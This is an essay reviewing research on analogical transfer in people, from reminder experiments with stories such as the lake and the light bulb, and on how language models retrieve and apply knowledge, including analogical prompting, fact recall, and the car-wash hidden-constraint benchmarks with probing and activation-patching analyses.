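Anolli and colleagues conclude that access to a source consists of retrieving it from memory and identifying its connection with the target. Christensen and Schunn explain that Brian Ross had already distinguished remembering an earlier example from noticing that it is the one to use. Anolli and colleagues added an experiment that changes one without changing the other.

Their results are hard to reconcile with any theory in which a source leads to transfer once it is active enough. Holyoak and Koh's account is close to this, because each shared feature adds activation until the stored source passes a threshold. In computer models of analogy, too, most of the difficulty tends to lie in finding the source. Trench and colleagues describe the usual view, in which people easily line up two situations that are both in working memory but seldom retrieve a distant one. On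 that view, a reminder should remove most of the difficulty because it puts the story and the problem in mind at once, but it had no measurable effect.

The seven experiments are consistent with a weaker version of the activation theory, in which activation is necessary for transfer but not sufficient.

The results do change how one might read Holyoak and Koh's experiment, though. They took the higher rate of unprompted success with lasers than with ultrasound to mean that surface similarity helps people find the source. But a laser in the story and X-rays in the problem may also suggest to people that the two belong together. Surface similarity could therefore have improved recognition, retrieval or both. (The surface features that Anolli and colleagues added evidently did not have this effect when combined with a reminder. They may have been too slight, or the lake and the bulb too far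 apart to begin with.)

Trench and colleagues suggest a reason why people can have the solution in mind and not see that it applies, although they offer it to explain why deliberately searching memory helps so little with problem solving. In an open-ended problem, people can often tell which features are important only after they have found a solution. The radiation problem includes no information that weak rays add up where they cross, and some people may even assume that rays from opposite directions would cancel out. Until solvers realize that the rays add up, a story about dividing up an army has no obvious bearing on the problem, because that fact is most of what makes the story relevant.

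If that is right, a relevance hint works by giving people a reason to keep comparing two things that don't seem to match. They learn from the hint that the comparison will be useful, which they couldn't have known from the materials.

### Evidence that people also fail to retrieve the source

Perfetto, Bransford and Franks, who ran the riddle study, held the opposite view, that retrieval itself fails. Their comparison of informed and uninformed people cannot establish this, for the reason given at the start. But it is plausible for riddles, because anyone who recalls the sentence about the minister practically has the answer, so a person who fails has probably not recalled it. With the lake and the light bulb, people still have much more to work out after they recall the story, so each group of researchers may be right about its own materials.

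More direct evidence comes from asking people what they were reminded of. In the study by Trench and colleagues, everyone in the analysis could describe the fire chief's story adequately afterwards, yet more than 60% said that it had not come to mind, even briefly, while they worked on the tumour problem. The question asked whether a story had come to mind at all, so people who remembered the fire chief's story but dismissed it should have answered yes. Self-reports are fallible, and people can easily forget a fleeting thought, but a large share of them would have had to forget for the true figure to be close to 100% rather than the reported 37%.

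People seem to have the same trouble with events from their own lives. In *Retrieving a Distant Analog From Memory in Daily Life is Very Unlikely*, Olguín, Tavernini and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether such events are easier to retrieve, since people understand familiar situations better than a story they have read once for an experiment. They used a questionnaire in an earlier session to find participants who had been through a suitable event. Retrieval remained very unlikely even under what the researchers considered the best conditions for storing the event.

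In some tasks, people retrieve more when they search on purpose. When Trench and colleagues asked students why a litre of alcohol and a litre of water make only 1.9 litres, 28% reported thinking of an earlier story about filling a swimming pool with stones of two sizes. Among students who were also told to look for analogous phenomena, 45% did. Trench, Martinez Frontera and Rivas (2024), in *Deliberate search for analogous cases aids the retrieval and transfer*, report that searching on purpose improves the retrieval and use of material that people had not stored very well. An instruction to search could increase retrieval only if some people were not already retrieving the material.

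An instruction to search for analogies isn't a pure reminder either. It names no source, but it tells people that a case from another field may be useful. Any case they then find is already a candidate, so they don't have to discover that an old story might matter. The reminder about the lake did almost the opposite, since it supplied the right story but no reason to use it.

Anolli and colleagues gave people the right story without saying that it mattered, and success stayed at about 10%. Trench and colleagues told people working on the tumour problem that analogies matter, without saying which one, and hardly any more of them thought of the fire chief. Gick and Holyoak's hint supplied both pieces of information, or nearly so, since it narrowed the search to three stories. That could explain why it worked so much better than either kind of help alone. However, these studies used different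 materials and measures, so a single experiment that varied both kinds of help would be much better evidence.

### Noticing a connection without being told

Christensen and Schunn object to Anolli and colleagues' other claim, that access to an analogy is not spontaneous. They cite Ross, Ryan and Tenpenny (1989), who pointed out that earlier studies had shown only that people often fail to use relevant information when expected to, not that they never use it. They also criticize most studies for measuring access by counting correct solutions, so that someone who thinks of the right source but cannot apply it gets the same score as someone who never thought of it.

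Their own study with the puzzle booklets avoids this problem. They recorded on video which puzzle a student turned to after seeing the solution to a matching one, and they scored separately whether the student then solved it. In the later part of the session, students who had not yet caught on to the purpose of the interruptions went straight to the right puzzle 66% of the time on average, compared with the 16% expected from their usual behaviour after an unrelated puzzle. In the early part, when most students were working through the booklet in order, the figures were 28% and 1%.

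This is good evidence that people can notice a connection without being told of one, but noticing does not guarantee success. Students solved 67% of the puzzles they returned to at once. They left about a third unsolved, even though they had just read the answer to a matching puzzle and had gone to the right page. When they did not return at once, they still solved 32%, twice the rate after an unrelated puzzle (16%). Students reported being aware of the connection in 17 of those 20 later successes.

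The study is less of a problem for the lake experiments than it first appears. Christensen and Schunn object to judging spontaneous access against performance after a hint, but the important comparison in the lake experiments is between a reminder and no reminder. Their objection does apply to the 10% or so in both groups. Some of these people may have made the connection for themselves, and we can't tell how many without a group that never read the story.

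The puzzles also had more in common on the surface than a lake and a light bulb. To match a puzzle about a tennis tournament, Christensen and Schunn wrote one about Vikings who fight one another to reach Valhalla. A match and a fight play the same part in the two puzzles, but the words are also close in meaning, as in "boxing match" and "boxing fight". Christensen and Schunn place their materials somewhere between surface and structural similarity. They argue that the results are still interesting because surface similarity is one of the useful features that memory normally works with.

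The difference may also arise because the students had already tried the puzzle and given up. One theory that Christensen and Schunn set out to test, opportunistic assimilation, holds that failing at a problem leaves a trace in memory, so later information that fits the problem brings it back to mind. If so, someone who is stuck may be more likely to notice relevant information than someone who has only just read the problem. The results fit the theory but don't isolate this cause, since every matching puzzle came after a failed attempt.

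### One lake and one bulb

All seven experiments used the same story and problem, apart from changes meant to make the reminder more effective. The number of participants is therefore a poor guide to how general the result is. Testing many people on one story and problem tells us a lot about how people handle that pair, but much less about how they use analogies in general.

The lake and the bulb are also an imperfect match. Even with a hint, about 40% of people failed to solve the problem, compared with one of the twelve people given a hint in Gick and Holyoak's Experiment IV. Someone could reasonably have remembered the lake, compared it briefly with the bulb and decided that it was no help. With a closer match, more people might see the relevance as soon as they remembered the source, and reminders might then work. The riddles would be a good way to test this.

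People may also fail to use a source because they stored it poorly. In four experiments, *Explaining away the negative effects of evaluation on analogical transfer* found that people who had evaluated the solution to an earlier problem used it less often on a later one, and remembered the earlier problem less well. Evaluating the solution seems to have added extraneous material to their memory that obscured the useful part. When people explained the solution before evaluating it, the harm disappeared. A reminder may therefore bring back a version of the source in which the solution is hard to find. But poor storage can explain only part of the lake story result, because the hint groups had read the same story and 61% of their members remembered enough of it to solve the problem.

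*The role of retrieval practice in memory and analogical problem-solving* (2018) tested whether people use a source more readily after practising recalling it. In the first of its two experiments, people who did general recall practice remembered the material better a week later than people who copied or reread it, but there was no evidence that they were better at applying it. In the second, people practised recalling only the information most relevant to the problems. They remembered that information better, were better at identifying what the source and target had in common, and applied the solution more successfully once they had a hint. The practice had minimal effect on whether they recognised the information's relevance without prompting.

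This agrees with the finding about the lake, although the two tests strengthened memory in different ways. Practice makes a memory easier to retrieve later, while a reminder supplies it during the problem, so well-practised people may still not have thought of the source at the right moment. The second experiment also suggests that recalling the source and seeing its relevance aren't fully independent. People who knew the important part of the source well could see more of what it shared with the target, at least when asked to compare the two.

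## Analogy problems and recall prompts given to language models

Keith Holyoak, who ran the 1980 experiments with the general's story, later repeated part of them on a language model. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave the radiation problem to text-davinci-003, then the newest version of GPT-3. In some conditions, the prompt included one or more stories before the problem.

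| Text before the problem | GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Place a radioactive source in or near the tumour |
| The general's story | Weak rays along different paths |
| The lightbulb story, with lasers | Weak rays from several directions |
| The lightbulb story, with ultrasound | Weak rays from several directions |
| The general's story between the wine merchants and the twins | Place a radioactive source in the tumour, or use a strong beam from outside |
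| The same three stories and the hint from 1980 | Weak rays along different paths, "the same tactic as the general" |

When the general's story appeared between the two irrelevant ones, GPT-3 gave much the same answer as it had with no story. With the hint, it gave the dispersion solution again, as did most people who received the hint in Experiment IV.

The evidence for this is one answer per row. The researchers set the model to always pick the likeliest next word, so asking again would have produced nearly the same text. With this setting, a hint that raised the chance of a decisive word from 45% to 55% could also produce the same answers as one that raised it from 1% to 99%. Webb and colleagues call the test preliminary and qualitative.

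GPT-3's "failures" are also not obviously bad answers. Doctors do place radioactive sources in tumours. GPT-3 described stereotactic radiotherapy as a strong beam from outside, but in practice this treatment usually aims many beams at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 had therefore named a treatment that uses the dispersion solution but left the multiple beams out of its description.

Another difficulty is that the radiation problem and its solution are on the web and probably in the training data. GPT-3 could name the year and journal of Gick and Holyoak's study, although Webb and colleagues found no sign that it had memorised the analogy. They also point to its success with the less famous lightbulb stories. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because any story about converging beams could prompt a model to recall a stored solution to the radiation problem.

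The hint has the same weakness, since its wording came from the 1980 study. It may have helped GPT-3 connect the general with the doctor, or made the published answer more likely. Giving the hint with only the stories about the wine merchants and the twins would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

GPT-3 could also identify an analogy without being able to use it. In a task designed for children, the solver reads about a genie who uses his magic staff to pull a distant bottle closer, then has to move gumballs to a bowl that is out of reach. When asked, GPT-3 correctly matched the bowls to the bottles and the gumballs to the genie's jewels. But its solution, which involved cutting a tube in half and tying a paper rope to a walking cane, would not have worked. Webb and colleagues attribute this failure to weak physical reasoning, which would mean that GPT-3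 failed when applying the source story to the problem.

The preprint server arXiv seems to have no repeat of the test with distractors and a hint that uses new stories and models from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest study is *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025), which gave people and GPT-4 two stories and two problems, with each story helping with only one problem. It tests whether the solver matches them correctly, not whether the solver uses a story that nobody has pointed out. A proper repeat would need a new problem as well as new stories, because a current model may already know the answer to Duncker's.

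### Choosing the analogous story

There is more evidence on whether models can recognise an analogy when asked to look for one. Several studies use 18 sets of stories by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus. In one set, a teacher sets fire to the principal's office because he has raised his own salary and refused to raise hers. The solver must choose between two stories about a sailor who attacks his captain's cabin. In the correct one, the sailor wants revenge because the captain is taking a holiday and has refused the crew one. In the other, he attacks out of impatience, and the captain announces his holiday only afterwards.

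Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave these sets to GPT-4 twice, once with each story first. GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 sets when the right story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. If order made no difference to GPT-4, five changed answers would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time. GPT-4 also did better with the right story first in Webb and colleagues' own data (16 against 11), so the effect is probably real.

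In the original sets, the correct story often follows the source almost sentence by sentence, so a solver could find it without understanding why anything happened. Lewis and Mitchell therefore paraphrased the correct stories. GPT-4's score fell from 31 of 36 to 26 of 36, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. GPT-4's drop is larger, but the researchers acknowledge that 18 stories are too few to tell whether it is more sensitive to wording. Lewis and Mitchell also used only simple prompts and left testing models trained to reason for later work. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) similarly reports that, on a separate benchmark of analogies between narratives, models did well when surface and structure pointed to the same answer and struggled when the analogy was not apparent on the surface.

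A model can improve its own score on the 18 sets by writing about the stories first. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) had models write hints for themselves and then answer with the hints in the prompt. Over 1,800 runs, GPT-4o rose from 82% to 89%, and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models from 85% to 92%. The tester added no information about the stories, so the model produced this gain itself, but its "hints" were close to full answers. In the printed example, the model explains that revenge motivates the sailor in one story and impatience in the other. The template for writing the hints also lists the correct story first, and GPT-4 did better with that order in Lewis and Mitchell's test, so part of the gain may come from order.

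### Asking a model to recall similar problems

In all these tests the experimenter supplies the source, but Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, had the model supply it. They prompted the model to recall a few relevant problems, explain how to solve each, and then solve the one it was given, a method called analogical prompting. Asked for the chance that two pilots both get fish for dinner, GPT-3.5 wrote three problems about drawing balls or marbles from a bag and then answered correctly.

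Analogical prompting improved accuracy by an average of about 4 points over other prompts. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% with a step-by-step prompt to 77.8% with analogical prompting on the school problems in GSM8K, and from 33.9% to 37.3% on the harder competition problems in MATH. The method didn't help text-curie-001, a much weaker model, because a model can't recall useful problems that it never learned to solve. That model solved 2% of GSM8K with every prompt except one, which supplied similar solved problems and raised its accuracy to 3%.

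Some of the larger gains depend on the baseline. For text-davinci-002, Yasunaga and colleagues report 22% on GSM8K with a step-by-step prompt and 48% with analogical prompting. But Kojima and colleagues had already reported 40.7% with a step-by-step prompt on the same model and benchmark, perhaps because they asked for the final number separately. Against that baseline, the gain from analogical prompting is about 7 points rather than 26.

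It is also unclear whether the recalled examples are what helps the model. Yasunaga and colleagues examined 50 problems that the model had solved and 50 that it had not. The model's examples were relevant and correct for 35 of the solved problems and 28 of the unsolved ones, a difference that could easily be chance. In 12 of those 28 failures, the gap between the examples and the new problem was too large, and in another 8 the model followed an example too closely.

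In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested whether examples need to be relevant by asking GPT-3.5 for ones unrelated to the problem.

| Examples the model wrote for itself | GSM8K | MATH | Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant problems | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| Problems "not applicable" to the target | 75.5% | 36.1% | 61.9% |
| Random problems of the same type | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
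| Random problems of other types | 76.3% | 34.1% | 56.4% |
| Random biology problems | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

Relevant examples did best on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which involve logic, time and sorting words, but worst on both sets of mathematics problems. For algebra, an example question about photosynthesis apparently helped more than another algebra problem.

The irrelevant examples may not have helped, though. Qin and colleagues did not run a test without examples, but GPT-3.5 had scored 75.0% on GSM8K in Yasunaga and colleagues' tests when it was given only the question. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples of problems, but it suggests that irrelevant examples did little and relevant ones did some harm.

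One reason for the harm is that relevant problems are harder, so the model more often gets them wrong. When Qin and colleagues checked 50 examples of each kind written for MATH, 62% of the relevant ones had correct solutions, compared with 86% of the random mathematics problems. They then put the examples into a new prompt with answers from GPT-4, a stronger model. With these answers, relevant examples gave the highest score on MATH, 44.4%, compared with 41.2% and 40.0% for two irrelevant kinds. Relevance therefore seems to help on hard mathematics if the examples are correct, but GPT-3.5 could not write enough correct ones itself, and GPT-4's answers amount to a content hint.

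(Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation either. Replacing the answers in the examples with random numbers lowered the MATH scores by less than 2 points.)

"Recall" is a loose word here, because nothing shows that GPT-3.5 retrieved the problem about marbles from its training data rather than making it up. Analogical prompting resembles telling people to look for analogies, which did little to help Trench and colleagues' students with the tumour problem.

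### Facts that a model has stored but fails to recall

Recall is easier to study with single facts. A model that gets a question wrong may never have stored the answer, or may have stored it but failed to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

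One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model has stored a fact like this, the researchers give it the original article up to the point where the answer appears, and have it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it can recall the fact, they ask four questions without the article. Two ask where Oasis first played, in different words, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model answers each question eight times. Let $g(q)$ be the share of its gradable answers to question $q$ that are correct. Then

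- the fact is *encoded* if $g(q) > 0.5$ on at least one of the two tasks with the article;
- the fact is *known* if $g(q) > 0.5$ on all four questions without it.

By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Models like these failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers call thinking, and 11–12% with it. By this measure, most of the strongest models' remaining errors are therefore failures of recall.

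The definitions exaggerate the gap, however, because a fact needs one pass to count as encoded and four to count as known. A model that passes every question with probability 0.9, independently and whether or not it sees the article, would encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts but know only $0.9^4 = 66\%$. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the actual distortion is smaller. Calderon and colleagues chose the stricter rule because, they argue, a model that knows a fact should be able to answer in either direction. But even on direct questions alone, GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

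Failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but it recalled only 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts, respectively. The strict rule probably widens this difference too. Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts when the reversed question asked for the band, and 83% when the direct question asked for the club. With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. This is good evidence that the models had stored the link between band and club in some usable form, since they could recognise an answer they failed to produce.

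Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a reasoning model had encoded but could not otherwise recall, compared with only 5–20% of facts it had not encoded. Thinking also made the correct answers more consistent, so the gain does not come from varying the answers and occasionally getting one right. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored. They cite concurrent work by Gekhman and colleagues (2026), who attribute the benefit partly to the extra computation and partly to related facts that the model writes down while thinking.

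This is the most plausible reading, but the comparison does not rule out that the model infers the answer from other things it knows. A model that can answer when given the article may also know more about the subject, and so have more to reason from. The article itself could narrow down the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. They tested only facts from Wikipedia, so the share of stored facts may be lower for less public material.

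### Text in the prompt and activated memory

Recall alone is enough when the question makes clear how to use what is recalled. A model that recalls that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk has nothing left to recognise or adapt. The same is true of the riddle about the man who marries twenty women. Mathematics problems, like the lake story for people, also require recognising how an example applies and adapting it, and GPT-3.5 failed many of them even after writing relevant and correct examples.

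GPT-3's failure with the distractors does not look like a failure of recall either, because the prompt included the general's story word for word. People in Experiment IV, by contrast, may not have thought of the general.

A story in a prompt differs from a story that a person has in mind. Models like GPT-3 compare each part of the text with the parts before it and draw more on some parts than on others. The whole prompt is available at every step, but a paragraph about roads and mines may have very little influence while the model is writing about tumours. Placing a source in the prompt activates it only in the limited sense that the model can use it, whether or not it affects the answer.

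The effect of a reminder therefore depends on where the source is. If the source is a fact from training, having the model write it down adds text that it can then work from. If the source is already in the prompt, repeating it adds no information, though it could still change how much the model draws on it. Webb and colleagues report no condition in which the model repeats a source from the prompt, which would be the closest parallel to the experiments with the lake. A tester could have the model summarise all three stories just before the radiation problem, without saying that any of them mattered. If the model then gave the dispersion solution, the general's story had probably had too little influence before. If it still needed the hint, it had more likely failed to recognise that the story was relevant.

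A person who has solved the tumour problem with the help of the story about the general may remember the solution a week later, but Webb and colleagues note that GPT-3 went back to its original answer once the story was no longer in its context.

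## Models that hold a fact and do not apply it

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

The question soon became a popular test. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, required each model to choose between the two words and give its reasoning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Says Walk* that only five of the 53 answered correctly across repeated trials. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the failure to salience bias, in which the stated distance of 50 metres influences the answer but the unstated need for the car does not.

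These models almost certainly know that a car wash can't clean a car that isn't there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 trials. The follow-up question is a strong hint, but it contains no fact about car washes, so the model must have supplied the relevant fact itself.

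Jo estimates that about a tenth of the wrong answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. One advised the owner to walk and then drive the car through the wash bay on arrival. In those answers, the model stated the fact but did not treat it as decisive.

Jo also tried something close to a reminder, stating in the instructions before the question that the owner was at home and that her car, a 2022 Honda Civic, was in the driveway, but not that this mattered. The model then recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials, which is better than none (p = .02), but it still failed 70% of the time despite being told where the car was. By contrast, reminding people of the lake story had no measurable effect.

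### What a correct answer leaves open

A model that says "drive" may have taken the car into account, or it may say "drive" to every question of this kind. Li and colleagues test which is true by changing the errand. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car, so the best answer is to walk.

They call the unstated requirement a hidden constraint, and they compare answers when the constraint is present and when it is absent. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model makes the cautious choice (here, driving) when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it makes the same choice when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is

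$$S = p_A - p_R$$

The usual test measures only $p_A$. A model that always outputs "drive" gets every car-wash question right, so $p_A = 1$. It also outputs "drive" for every gift-card question, so $p_R = 1$ and $S = 1 - 1 = 0$.

| Answer with a car to wash | Answer with a gift card to buy | Usual accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | 100% | 1 |
| Drive | Drive | 100% | 0 |
| Walk | Walk | 0% | 0 |
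| Walk | Drive | 0% | −1 |

Pairs like these are only informative if nothing else changes between the two versions. Li and colleagues audited 100 pairs from their first benchmark, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), and found that only 4 met their later standard for a minimal change. The two versions differed in length by about ten words on average.

Li and colleagues therefore built a second set, CORE-100, in which the two versions of each scenario differ in a single fact. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. Li and colleagues kept 100 in which at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and two auditors confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. Ten models then answered every version seven times in July 2026.

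| | Cautious choice, constraint present ($p_A$) | Cautious choice, constraint removed ($p_R$) | Selectivity ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.653 |
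| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |

Every model applied a constraint that was absent more often than it missed one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it made the cautious choice in 18% of trials where nothing called for it, so it ranks fourth on selectivity. The usual score overstates a model's average accuracy across the versions with and without the constraint by half the difference between the two error rates. For GPT-5.4, this is half of 0.306 − 0.084, or 11 points.

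Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, who scored 0.867. That score is too high to be a fair reference, because scenarios that divided these same raters were removed from the set. Even so, only six models have a 95% confidence interval entirely below it.

Questions of the car-wash type remain the hardest. These have a presence constraint, meaning that some object has to be at the destination. Across the sixteen scenarios of this type, the models respected the constraint 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other type. GPT-5.4 respected it in 47% of trials and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never failed. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

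### Two models that weigh the constraint alike

A model can also get the car-wash question right while giving the car no more weight than a model that gets it wrong. Li and colleagues found a case of this among seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to "walk" and "drive" as its answer:

$$s = \ln p(\text{walk}) - \ln p(\text{drive})$$

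The score is measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm scale. Each additional nat multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7, so a score of +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 for walking, and −3 means the same odds for driving. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for both the car wash and a trip to buy coffee.

Having a car to wash moved the score towards driving by a similar amount in both models, averaging 2.9 nats in Qwen3-32B and 2.5 nats in GPT-OSS-120B. At 100 metres, GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving but Qwen3-32B recommended walking, mainly because Qwen3-32B favoured walking more strongly to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B favoured walking by 8.4 nats and GPT-OSS-120B by only 0.9.

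GPT-OSS-120B therefore doesn't seem much better at noticing that an object has to be somewhere. It respected only 48% of the presence constraints in CORE-100, which is consistent with this.

All seven models also leaned further towards driving as the car wash got further away. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the constraint never settles the matter, because distance should make no difference when the car has to come along. That seems too strict. A model could reasonably become surer about driving as the distance grows, since both considerations then favour it. The stronger evidence is that six of the seven models actually chose walking at short distances. (The method also makes the model answer at once, so it may do better when it can reason first.)

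Weaker cues also did less harm in HOB, which includes 19 scenarios with strong, medium and weak versions of the same misleading cue. Average accuracy across 14 models was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

### Subtracting the effect of an extra sentence

If the model overlooks the constraint, the obvious remedy is to state it. In the couch example, Li and colleagues added to the prompt that the couch was far too heavy to carry. This falls between a reminder and a content hint, because a model presumably knows that couches are heavy, but the original prompt hadn't said that this one was.

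A better score after such a hint could have two causes. The model may have used what the hint said, or the extra words may have changed the answer in some other way, for example by drawing attention to the couch. Li and colleagues therefore wrote another version with an irrelevant clause of similar length in the same place, which said that the couch had a light grey fabric cover. Let $A$, $F$ and $E$ be the accuracy with the original prompt, with this neutral filler and with the stated constraint. Then

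$$E - A = (F - A) + (E - F)$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding a clause, and the second is the effect of its content. Qwen3-32B lost 2.3 points from the extra clause and gained 10.7 from its content, for a total gain of 8.4. The fillers had little effect on any of the ten models. The hint's content helped most where the model had often missed the constraint, adding 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B.

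In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 14 models on the same four versions (constraint present, removed, stated, and a neutral filler). All three researchers also worked on *The Model Says Walk*. Their scenarios came from HOB, but their selection has nearly the same name as the later, validated set. After subtracting the filler's effect, they found that the hint's content raised scores by 2 to 29 points.

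The largest of these figures, Llama 4 Scout's 29 points, overstates the benefit of the hint. The model scored 79.2% with the original prompt, 63.2% with the filler and 92.6% with the hint, so the hint raised its score by 13 points over the original prompt and the filler lowered it by 16. Reporting only $E - F$ would hide that drop. The fillers came from a stock of neutral sentences, matched by length and assigned to scenarios automatically, so some may have been distracting.

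Gemini had the smallest gain, 2 points. The hint itself had raised Gemini's accuracy by only 0.3 points, so this result does not support Li, Krishnan and Padman's claim that extra text can explain a large apparent gain from a hint.

### Reading the constraint inside the model

Li, Krishnan and Padman's main claim, stated in their title, is that models know the constraint but don't use it. To support this, they examined the internals of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each piece of the text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict something about the input. It is separate from the model and doesn't change it.

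The researchers trained a probe at each layer to tell whether the constraint was present or removed, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested the probes on scenarios not used in training. At the best layer, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, against 50% for guessing.

This does not show that the model uses the information. The probe finds whatever pattern best separates the two kinds of prompt, and the rest of the network may not use that pattern. A probe could probably also detect from the same hidden states whether the question gave the distance in metres or minutes, which has no bearing on whether to drive.

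The probe may have detected differences in wording rather than the constraint. HOB's paired prompts differ by about ten words, so the probe could have learned to distinguish a visit to buy something from a visit to have something done. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe at layer 4 already reached 87.5%, almost as high as at the best layer, and information available that early could well be about wording. Li, Krishnan and Padman do not report testing how well a classifier could do from the words alone.

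*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used probes on four models to predict what a user's request called for, such as looking something up, calculating, or changing a record. The probes got all three of their labels right for 92.5 to 94.8% of requests. To test whether the probes were only picking up on wording, Choo and colleagues also wrote requests with misleading wording. One asked how many cables a report called "Current Stock" listed, although the request itself gave the number. On these requests, the probes beat the best wording-based classifier by about 20 points or more.

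The same four models did much worse when they had to state the labels in words, and Choo and colleagues describe the information as present but "silent". However, each probe had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had only four examples in the prompt. The models could have done worse partly because they had not learned the researchers' categories.

### Moving a hidden state from one prompt to another

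To find out whether a hidden state affects the answer, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, save a hidden state, and substitute it for the corresponding state in a run on a different prompt. Li, Krishnan and Padman saved the state at the end of the prompt that stated the constraint, using the layer where the probe performed best, and inserted it into the run on the original prompt. They measured how far this moved the model towards the right answer and away from the tempting one.

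The right answer gained 6.4 nats in Qwen3-14B, multiplying its odds by about 590, but lost 0.07 nats in GPT-OSS-20B, which is practically no change.

Before the repair, Qwen3-14B already favoured the right answer by 1.4 nats on average, or odds of about 4 to 1, so the repair is less complete than it sounds. Li, Krishnan and Padman don't report how many wrong answers became right.

The inserted state might also have carried over, instead of the constraint, an answer the model had already reached. If so, the same patch should have pushed the model strongly towards the cautious answer even when the constraint was absent. The shift was only 0.8 nats, which is some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Inserting states from unrelated scenarios would be another good check, but the paper mentions such a control without giving its results.

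The patch inserts a state taken from a prompt that stated the constraint, so it is in effect a hint given inside the network. Its success suggests that Qwen3-14B can use the constraint once it is supplied, but even a perfect repair would be little evidence that the model had inferred the constraint from the original question and then ignored it.

The failure with GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to interpret. The model's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 94.1% when the prompt stated the constraint in words, so it can evidently use the constraint. The patch changed only one position in one layer, and the constraint may affect the answer by another route. GPT-OSS-20B also normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the answer may be determined during that reasoning rather than at the end of the prompt.

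Jo's follow-up question is therefore still better evidence than the probes that a model knows the constraint. However, nobody has shown that Sonnet 4.5 fails for the same reason as the two open-weight models.

### Prompts and selectivity

Li and colleagues tested whether better prompts would make models more selective on CORE-100. They used three separate prompts with each of four models, telling them to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be met, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable gain, a 0.04 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was told to break down the goal.

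Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions raised the share of HOB prompts it answered correctly in all ten trials from 65.8% to 74.8%. But on CORE-100, the same request left its usual accuracy almost unchanged and lowered its selectivity by 0.04.

Llama 4 Scout's overall score on HOB also rose with the prompt, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the whole gain came from questions where the constraint was absent. The prompt was supposed to help on questions where a constraint applied, but it lowered the model's score on those from 66.9% to 57.0%.

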